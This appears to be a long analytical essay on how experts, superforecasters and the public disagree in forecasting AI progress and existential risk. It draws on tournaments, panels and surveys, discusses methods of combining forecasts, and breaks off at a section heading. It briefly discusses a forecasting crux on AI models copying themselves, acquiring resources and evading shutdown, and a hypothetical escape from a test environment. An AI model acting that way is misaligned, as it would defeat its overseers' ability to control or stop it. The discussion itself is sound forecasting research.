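Few experiments on discussion have dealt with AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

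| How much people had heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, as one would expect, because they had heard the least beforehand. Only two experts changed theirs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models might understand human goals because they learn from human data.

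Overall, the median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. There was no control group, so some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

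Before the talk, people's estimates did not depend significantly on how much they had heard about the subject. Afterwards, people who had heard less about it beforehand tended to give higher estimates.

Many people also became more confident, especially the newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. That may be true, but the students in Zurich also became more confident after seeing each other's answers, even though their groups had become no more accurate. The Harvard survey can't show whether the updated beliefs were closer to the truth.

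Reading seems to have less effect on people who already know the field. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

### Which conditions do questions about AI meet?

The experimental results are fairly consistent with each other if we assume that discussion helps under certain conditions. People should form their own estimates before they hear anyone else's. Different members should know different relevant things, and share them. Nobody should have much more influence than the rest, unless there is good reason to trust that person. And the group should be able to recognise a right answer, or at least a bad argument.

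An organiser can easily collect estimates before a discussion, as the 2022 tournament did. Making those estimates independent is harder. Many people who think about AI risk have read the same books and know the same people, so their errors may be correlated before the meeting starts, and no procedure at the meeting can undo that.

Knowledge about AI is spread across disciplines, which is the best reason to bring them together. Uneven influence is more of a problem. In an open discussion, a famous computer scientist may sway the group too much, like the person with too many connections in Becker's experiment, even though she is famous for building AI systems and not for predicting how governments will react to them. Keeping participants anonymous helps to limit this influence.

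Long-run questions fail the last condition. Groups in Becker's equal networks improved because accurate people held on to their estimates. But Becker notes that on yes-or-no questions, confidence seems to go with accuracy only when the majority is right, so discussion could strengthen the majority's belief when it is wrong. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 is a yes-or-no question, even though people answer it with a probability. Someone who refuses to move from 0.1% or from 50% may know something that others don't, or may just be stubborn.

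Parts of the question are easier to check. A historian can show a computer scientist how long factories took to reorganise around electric motors, and the computer scientist can show the historian what current AI systems do when given a task. Discussion is likely to improve their answers to such questions, as it improved the accuracy of teams in the Good Judgment Project. None of these experiments gives much reason to expect that discussion would also improve their estimates of the final probability of catastrophe.

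### Two ways to combine 20% and 0.12%

After eight weeks of argument in 2023, the median forecasts of the concerned and skeptical groups were still 20% and 0.12%. If discussion won't bring them together, anyone who wants a single number has to choose a rule for combining them. The arithmetic mean is

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (one to four), and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012. The combined odds are

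√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173,

which is a probability of about 1.7%. The two rules differ by a factor of six.

The arithmetic mean is right if one group's forecast is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one. For forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, it gives a risk of 10.06%. Also, because a Brier score is a squared error, the arithmetic mean of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average.

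The geometric mean of the odds handles new evidence better than the arithmetic mean because it gives the same result whether forecasts are updated before or after they are combined. Suppose both groups learn something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The 20% forecast rises to 50% and the 0.12% forecast to 0.48%, which gives an arithmetic mean of 25.2%. Averaging the original forecasts first gives 10.06%, which the same evidence raises to 30.9%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 6.5% in either order. Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, recommended the geometric mean in 2021, partly because it had done well on questions that had already resolved. Such questions are weak evidence about probabilities as low as 0.12%, for the same reason that Brier scores are.

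A weakness of the geometric mean is that one extreme forecast can nearly determine it. If the skeptics' figure were one in a billion, like that of the skeptic called Claire, the combined probability would fall from 1.7% to about 0.0016%. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. It would stay at about 10%, because changing a forecast from 0.12% to one in a billion barely affects it. The geometric mean was more accurate than the arithmetic mean for murders in Switzerland, but in that case a few students had hugely overestimated the number. Nobody knows whether the concerned group has overestimated the risk from AI or the skeptics have underestimated it.

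The arithmetic mean seems easier to defend for these two groups. The geometric mean suits people who would update on new evidence in the same way, but the 2023 participants often disagreed about what the same event would show, so it is more natural to treat their forecasts as two competing accounts of the world, at most one of which is close to right.

But the two accounts need not have equal weight. The $500 billion safety rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 5%, so with equal weights the government would adopt it under the arithmetic mean and reject it under the geometric mean. If the skeptics get 90% of the weight, the arithmetic mean is 2.1% and the geometric mean is 0.2%, so the government rejects the rule either way. If the concerned group gets 90%, the means are 18% and 13%, so it adopts the rule either way.

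## Do events and track records bring forecasters together?

A government that wants to give more weight to either the skeptics or the concerned group of 2023 needs a reason to choose between them, and the obvious reason is a record of accurate forecasts. Track records work fairly well for this in geopolitics. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu note in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that people who have forecast accurately tend to keep doing so.

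Events could also reduce disagreement without anyone having to choose between the groups. If people disagree because they expect different things, their forecasts should move closer together as they see what happens. Both ideas can now be partly tested, because the outcomes of some questions from the 2022 tournament are known and a newer panel has answered one of its questions twice.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

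By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts that September. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

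| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score was about 0.58 and the superforecasters' was about 0.82, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

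The experts were less surprised, though, having given the four results probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so if the results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts' view of AI progress 65 times as much as the superforecasters'. But the results aren't independent, because a single surprise about how fast language models would improve could explain most of them. If they amount to one surprise, the factor is only about 2.5.

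Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In these examples, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

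Over the full set of questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

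Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. If a price has fallen from $10 to $8 over two years, the first rule predicts $8 two years later and the second predicts $6. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly, or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success is a reason to respect base rates on ordinary questions, but a poor reason to rely on them for extinction, since a rule that predicts no change would score perfectly every year until extinction happened.

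The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. It did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and it didn't clearly beat the trend. The gain from combining forecasts was more than five times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. So for an organiser asking short-run questions, inviting enough forecasters matters more than which kind to invite.

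### Why trusting the best scorers doesn't settle the argument

The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' forecasts of long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This means that trusting whoever scores best won't settle the dispute, because track records can only change a combined forecast if people with good records forecast differently from everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all forecasters put some risk at 0.1% and half at 10%, with the same split among accurate and inaccurate forecasters. A government that listens only to the most accurate quarter will face the same dispute among fewer people. Giving accurate forecasters extra weight in an average won't help either, since the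 extra weight falls equally on both sides.

In 2022, however, the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The new scores, which measure accuracy about events, show no such pattern, so the earlier result may reflect participants' understanding of other forecasters more than their understanding of the risks.

The absence of a correlation doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 before it counts as statistically significant, and a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Noise shrinks a correlation according to

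observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is how closely the scores would match the scores from a second, similar set of questions. If the reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. Everyone in the tournament was also fairly good at forecasting, which leaves less variation in skill to compare with anything else. A modest connection could easily have gone unnoticed.

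On the four results above, scoring people on the AI questions alone would favour the experts, who are also the more worried group. But someone can correctly expect rapid progress on mathematics problems without knowing anything special about whether rapid progress leads to disaster. Benchmark results test only the first of many steps in the argument that AI will lead to disaster, and the two groups disagreed most about the later steps.

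The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but both groups consider a no much more likely, and that would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would barely affect how far to trust either group.

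### A panel that keeps answering

The institute started a larger project in June 2025 to record what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public expect from AI, and why. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is the white paper that describes it. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 AI policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Of the economists, 54 are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

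This group is more senior than the tournament's AI experts, whose short careers had drawn criticism. It may be unusual in other ways, since some busy professors would decline to fill in surveys for three years. Most of the participating members of the public had also been especially engaged in earlier research, although the institute reweights their answers to match the American population.

Members receive a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly every month. They give probabilities or ranges and explain their reasoning, and the first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanations. Most questions will have clear answers, some within months, so the institute can score the panel as it goes. It also plans to repeat many questions, because only repeated answers from the same people can show whether their views are getting closer.

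### The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

One question in the first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel's own members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

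A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is not the same as giving them a 55% chance of winning. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences and raised them with the institute.

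Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

This is her best answer because the organisers penalised squared errors. If they had penalised the plain size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that share is the most likely. And if she misread the question, as the superforecaster David Mathers later admitted he had, she would answer 23%, so the same belief could enter the results as any of three numbers.

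The institute corrected its announcement on 25 November 2025 and also changed the white paper. Both now report that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended the format to titotal by arguing that a vote in 2030 can be scored, while a private opinion about which scenario came true can't. He added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. These are reasonable points, and the error affected one question out of 18. But that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, so it was among the most likely to be quoted. titotal proposes asking people directly for their own probability and adding separate questions that can be scored.

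Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was close to AGI, and this complaint may matter more in the long run. That scenario includes household robots that can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Events can hardly settle a dispute between people who read the same description and disagree about whether it has happened yet.

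Good Judgment, a company with a stake in the answer, also objected to the institute's summary of a later wave. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that "bullish" is the wrong word for superforecasters' expectations about AI beating them at forecasting, and that the full results point to a different conclusion. Anyone following the panel over time should compare its answers rather than summaries of them, and check that the wording of the question hasn't changed.

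### What changed in nine months

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its first questions, and it reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The table gives the average level expected by people who answered both times.

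| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. In the first survey, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought AI would most likely be the technology of a decade. In the second, the largest group (43%) chose the technology of a century, as did 53% of the experts. The superforecasters moved towards the experts, whereas in the 2022 tournament mainly the experts moved.

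Two things complicate the conclusion that events brought the groups together where argument had failed. The institute published the first results in November 2025, so by the following spring each group could have read the other's answers. Some of the movement may come from people shifting toward others' answers, an effect that worries critics of Delphi. Two groups' averages can also converge while individual forecasts move further apart. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level, so people drew opposite conclusions from the same nine months.

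In the same wave, respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI meant a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

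People may quote these dates without the condition that AGI happens at all. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it then happens by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The experts also gave 2065 as the year by which they were 75% sure, under the same condition, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

In 2022, the tournament's experts expected advanced AI in 2046 and its superforecasters in 2060. Superforecasters now give the earlier date, and the gap has shrunk from 14 years to three. This comparison is only suggestive because the people and definitions differ, but another forecast fits the same pattern. Asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

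Both groups still underestimate AI on tests of ability. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This was a smaller advance than it sounds, because 33% meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and other leading models had already solved three between them. But the median expert had again underestimated AI, even though the institute had published its evidence of earlier underestimates two months before the survey opened. Some panelists expected much more, including the top quarter of superforecasters, who forecast at least 60% by 2030.

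### Agreement about progress and agreement about extinction

The groups have moved closer on some questions, but none of them is about extinction. People can agree about when AGI will arrive and how much it will change the economy while still disagreeing about whether it will kill everyone, as the survey after the 2022 tournament showed.

In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a harmful event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. These estimates are much closer together than those in the tournament, where the two groups differed by a factor of eight about extinction. If the panel's superforecasters think the same way as the tournament's, they doubt that an AI disaster would grow large enough to kill everyone,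 and a smaller disaster will change their minds only if it shows how a much larger one could happen.

The institute published medians only for the experts' forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Their median probability of one by 2030 is 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. There are no earlier forecasts to compare these with, so they can't show whether views are converging. Panelists who expected a lower risk often argued that smaller disasters would lead governments to act in time. This argument is at least partly testable, because governments' reactions to the first serious incidents will be public.

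The newest published wave, from June and July 2026, turned to the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The forecast for economic growth in advanced economies in 2050 is 5% with rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. These forecasts are a useful baseline, and repeating them in a few years would show whether people who expect the same technology also come to expect the same consequences.

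### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

The cruxes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration are a stricter test, because the participants had said in advance how particular events would change their forecasts. The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

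No evaluator appears to have published a conclusion that meets all of this wording. Tests of one ability in a controlled setting don't meet it. An incident in which AI agents got out of a test environment and into another organisation's computers would not be enough by itself either, because an evaluator would still have to judge that the models could keep themselves running and avoid being shut down.

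Events often come close to meeting the terms of a forecasting question without meeting them. The survey's ninth wave asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count, because the models were already public. That was the right way to score the question, but after such an event a panelist could still reasonably change her mind about what governments are likely to do.

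The time that has passed without a yes should so far have made little difference. Yael, the typical concerned participant in the earlier example, gave the crux a 31.5% chance and catastrophe 22.9%. Suppose she thought a yes was equally likely to come at any time between mid-2023 and the end of 2030. After a little over three years without one, about 18 of the original 31.5 percentage points would remain, against 68.5 for a no. Her chance of a yes would then be 18/(18 + 68.5), or about 21%, and her probability of catastrophe would be

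0.21 × 30.5% + 0.79 × 19.4% = 21.7%.

She has probably moved even less than that, because anyone who expects AI to keep improving would expect a yes to come late in the period.

Nobody seems to have published a new round of forecasts from the 22 participants. Asking them again would take little effort, and it would test whether people can predict how evidence will change their minds, as the whole method assumes. Several of the skeptics said they wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. If they have since seen some they find convincing and still give the same forecasts, the lack of demonstrations was not what kept their estimates low.

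## Does the disagreement run between disciplines or within them?

Supporters of all six views assume that computer scientists, economists and security scholars expect different things from AI, and that their judgments therefore need combining. But economists may disagree with each other as much as they disagree with computer scientists. If so, a panel with one member from each field won't cover the range of opinion, and teaching experts the vocabulary of other fields won't narrow it.

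### What four groups forecast

Karger and colleagues came close to testing this assumption directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts to recruit the 121 economists and AI specialists, and the economists who took part were younger, more often European and less often cited than those invited. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference. But this weighting can't correct for an unusual interest in AI, which may be why some people agreed to take part.

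Respondents first gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people do it now. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios describe abilities, not adoption, so a respondent could expect rapid progress in the laboratory and slow change elsewhere.

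They then forecast economic outcomes without assuming any scenario, and again assuming each of the three. The first column below gives averages and the others give medians.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly growth in the late 2040s | The same, if progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force in 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
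| AI specialists | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Every group expects a large fall in the share of American adults in the labour force if progress is rapid, from about 62.6% at the start of 2025. The groups differ most about economic growth in that scenario. The gap between 3.5% and 5.3% a year would make one of two economies of the same initial size about 40% larger than the other after 20 years. No group's median growth forecast is close to 30% a year.

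Forecasts differ more within each discipline than between them. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.3% a year in the late 2020s and the median AI specialist expects 3.7%. The middle half of the economists' forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range four times as wide as the gap between the two medians.

A rough calculation from the paper's tables suggests that disagreement about the late 2040s is also mostly within disciplines. The variance of the growth forecasts is 4.7 among the economists, 5.2 among the AI specialists and 5.0 when both groups are pooled. If the two groups had very different average forecasts, pooling them would raise the variance well above the average for the separate groups, but it adds only about 2%. Most of the variance comes from each person's own uncertainty, but the gap between the groups accounts for less than a tenth even of the disagreement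 between individuals.

### Disagreement about pace and disagreement about effects

Suppose one economist expects growth of 2.4% and another expects 4.0% (the numbers are invented). They could have reached these figures in two different ways.

- They disagree about pace. Both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress and 6% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%.
- They disagree about effects. Both give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but if it happens, one expects 3% and the other 7%.

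To separate the two kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and split the total variance into four parts.

For the pair who disagree about pace, the two probabilities have a variance of 0.2² = 0.04 and rapid progress adds 4 percentage points of growth, so their disagreement contributes a variance of 0.04 × 4² = 0.64. The other pair's forecasts under rapid progress are each 2 points from their average, which gives a variance of 4. Rapid progress has a 40% chance, so their disagreement contributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Each person is also unsure which scenario will happen and what growth would be in a given scenario (a variance of 1 in this example). The table shows each part as a share of the total, for the invented pairs and for three sets of real forecasts.

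| Source of variance | Invented pair: pace | Invented pair: effects | Economists: growth, 2030 | Economists: labour force, 2050 | AI specialists: labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 23% | 21% | 78.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| People expect different effects in the same scenario | 0% | 34% | 16.1% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 62% | 45% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
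| People give the scenarios different probabilities | 15% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

For growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects is about 50 times as large as disagreement about its pace. Both are small compared with each economist's own uncertainty, which makes up over 80% of the variance, so two economists with different best guesses will often have ranges that mostly overlap.

The AI specialists' forecasts for the labour force in 2050 are the exception. More than 60% of the variance comes from disagreement among the specialists about the effects of the same AI, so one specialist's view on jobs is a poor guide to what AI experts think as a group.

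### Cunningham's contrary view

The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters largely share the same economic logic but disagree about whether very powerful AI will arrive. If he is right, Acemoglu and the economists who model explosive growth could accept each other's mechanisms and apply them to different technologies.

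The two findings conflict less than they seem to. As the invented example shows, disagreement about pace contributes

variance of people's probabilities × (extra growth expected from rapid progress)².

The economists in the survey expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2030, so their growth forecasts hardly depended on how likely they thought it was. If they had expected it to add more than about seven points, with all else equal, disagreement about the pace of progress would have been larger than disagreement about its effect on growth. Someone who thinks very capable AI would bring growth of 20% or 30% is well above that threshold. Cunningham's comparison includes people in the AI industry whose forecasts are higher than those of the specialists in the survey. So he may be right about the dispute between economists and the heads of AI companies, while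 Karger and colleagues are right about disputes among economists.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views. They also capped growth at 10% a year when they measured the spread of forecasts, so a forecast of 30% counted as 10%. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept answers close to past values.

Each scenario also combines office work with robotics, so two people who imagine "rapid progress" may picture very different robots. Their disagreement about technology would then count as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues reply that people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. That reduces the problem for 2030, but the scenarios stop there, and respondents had to make their own assumptions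 about the next 20 years of AI progress to forecast 2050. Some of the large disagreement about the labour force in 2050 could easily be disagreement about AI in the 2040s.

The variance calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists disagreed most about the slow one. The middle half of them gave it a probability between 17% and 60%, compared with 7% to 20% for the rapid one. Merging the two can't much affect the result for growth in 2030, because their median growth forecasts are only 2.0% and 2.6%. Even such a wide spread of probabilities would produce less than 2% of the variance.

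Another result supports Karger and colleagues. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to its longitudinal panel. The panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same as theirs.

### Four kinds of expert on one panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists over its first three waves. The gaps were small and rarely statistically significant.

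Individuals differed widely. A quarter of the experts gave AI a chance above 81% of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Across all the questions on which panelists could give a range, disagreement between people accounted for 51% of the variation and each person's own uncertainty for 49%.

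A gap that isn't statistically significant may still exist. With 76 computer scientists and 68 economists, a test will normally detect a gap only if the two groups' average forecasts differ by at least about a third of a standard deviation. But a gap of that size would explain less than 3% of the variation in their forecasts, so any gap the tests missed must be small.

When each field gets one seat on a panel, or supplies one probability in a chain, the result can depend heavily on who represents the field. A different economist, for example, might have given a very different number. Inviting several people from each field, chosen because they disagree with each other, would cover more of the range of views than adding another discipline.

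However, both studies mainly cover AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects, and neither compares disciplines on the risk of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, there was an eightfold gap on that risk between AI specialists and superforecasters, but superforecasters are not a discipline. Nobody seems to have checked whether economists and computer scientists with equal knowledge of AI would differ by as much.

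### What opponents disagree about in public

Forecasts don't show which steps of an argument people reject. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for those steps in nearly 500 long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated premises. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.

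They then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for claims that couldn't both be true. They called a disagreement a "root" if it would remain after the two people had settled their other disagreements.

One pair consists of Yann LeCun, who thinks people can manage the catastrophic risks, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. The models found seven disagreements between them, of which three were roots:

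- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones;
- whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. Both are also computer scientists, so no amount of dialogue between disciplines would have touched their dispute.

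Koçak and colleagues compared how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was the root of a disagreement. (Definitions make up the small remainder.)

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
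| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk and 86% of those about jobs. In both debates, value judgments make up a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. In the debate about AI companions, they make up a third of the disagreements and only a quarter of the premises, although with so few arguments the difference could be chance.

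The large share of forecasts in the debate about jobs doesn't favour Cunningham, because in the survey by Karger and colleagues, a forecast that new jobs will replace the old ones counts as a view about AI's economic effects, not about the pace of AI.

It is harder to know how far to trust the labels. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they had already reviewed an earlier version of the output for the same 30 summaries. They also checked only the extraction, not the later step in which the models compared arguments and classified the disagreements. Guests left over 40% of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them. For example, a guest interviewed about technology may never say that they care more about freedom than safety.

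### Why people in the same field disagree

Koçak and colleagues identify where people disagree but deliberately make no claim about why they hold different beliefs about cause and effect. The small gaps between fields are evidence against professional training as the explanation, at least for questions about capabilities and growth, although most efforts to combine disciplines take it for granted. If training were important, people would resemble others in their own field and become more like them with each year of study. Training could still matter within a discipline. The 69 economists included 24 who work on AI and 43 who work on growth and technology, and those specialties may teach quite different habits.

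Selection means that people choose a field because of what they already believe. A student who is frightened of AI is more likely to become an AI safety researcher than a labour economist. The differences would then exist before training and would not grow afterwards. Many of the tournament's experts had spent hundreds of hours on existential risk, which fits this account, but nobody recorded what they believed before they began.

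If social circles matter most, then people's friends and reading should predict their forecasts better than their degrees do, and changes of mind should spread among people who know each other. There is some evidence for the first prediction. The tournament's AI experts were far more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. Samotsvety members with fewer earlier ties to that movement gave a lower probability of an AI takeover than the group as a whole. But worried people also seek each other out, so these figures don't show whether the friendships or the worries came first.

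People may also differ in how far they trust an argument with many steps, as the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration seemed to. If this is a general habit, those who accept the long argument for AI risk should also accept long arguments about unrelated subjects. The podcast data provide weak evidence of such a difference. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47, but Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more thoroughly.

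Values are the usual explanation for disputes about risk. If values drive the disagreement, people with similar forecasts should still want different policies, and the survey found this. Economists and the public gave similar growth forecasts, but 57% of the public and only 14% of economists supported a federal job guarantee. Yet economists expected the guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey. They may have had other objections, such as cost or waste, so the gap may not be purely a difference in values.

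Values could also affect the forecasts themselves. Someone who dislikes regulation has a motive to believe that AI is easy to control, and would state that belief as a causal claim. The podcast analysis would then record a disagreement about causes. So although the low share of value judgments among the roots is good evidence of what people argue about, it is weak evidence of why they hold their views.

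Training has the least support of these explanations. Social circles and trust in long arguments fit the evidence on extinction better, though that evidence comes from small groups that the organisers recruited partly for their views.

### A study that could separate the explanations

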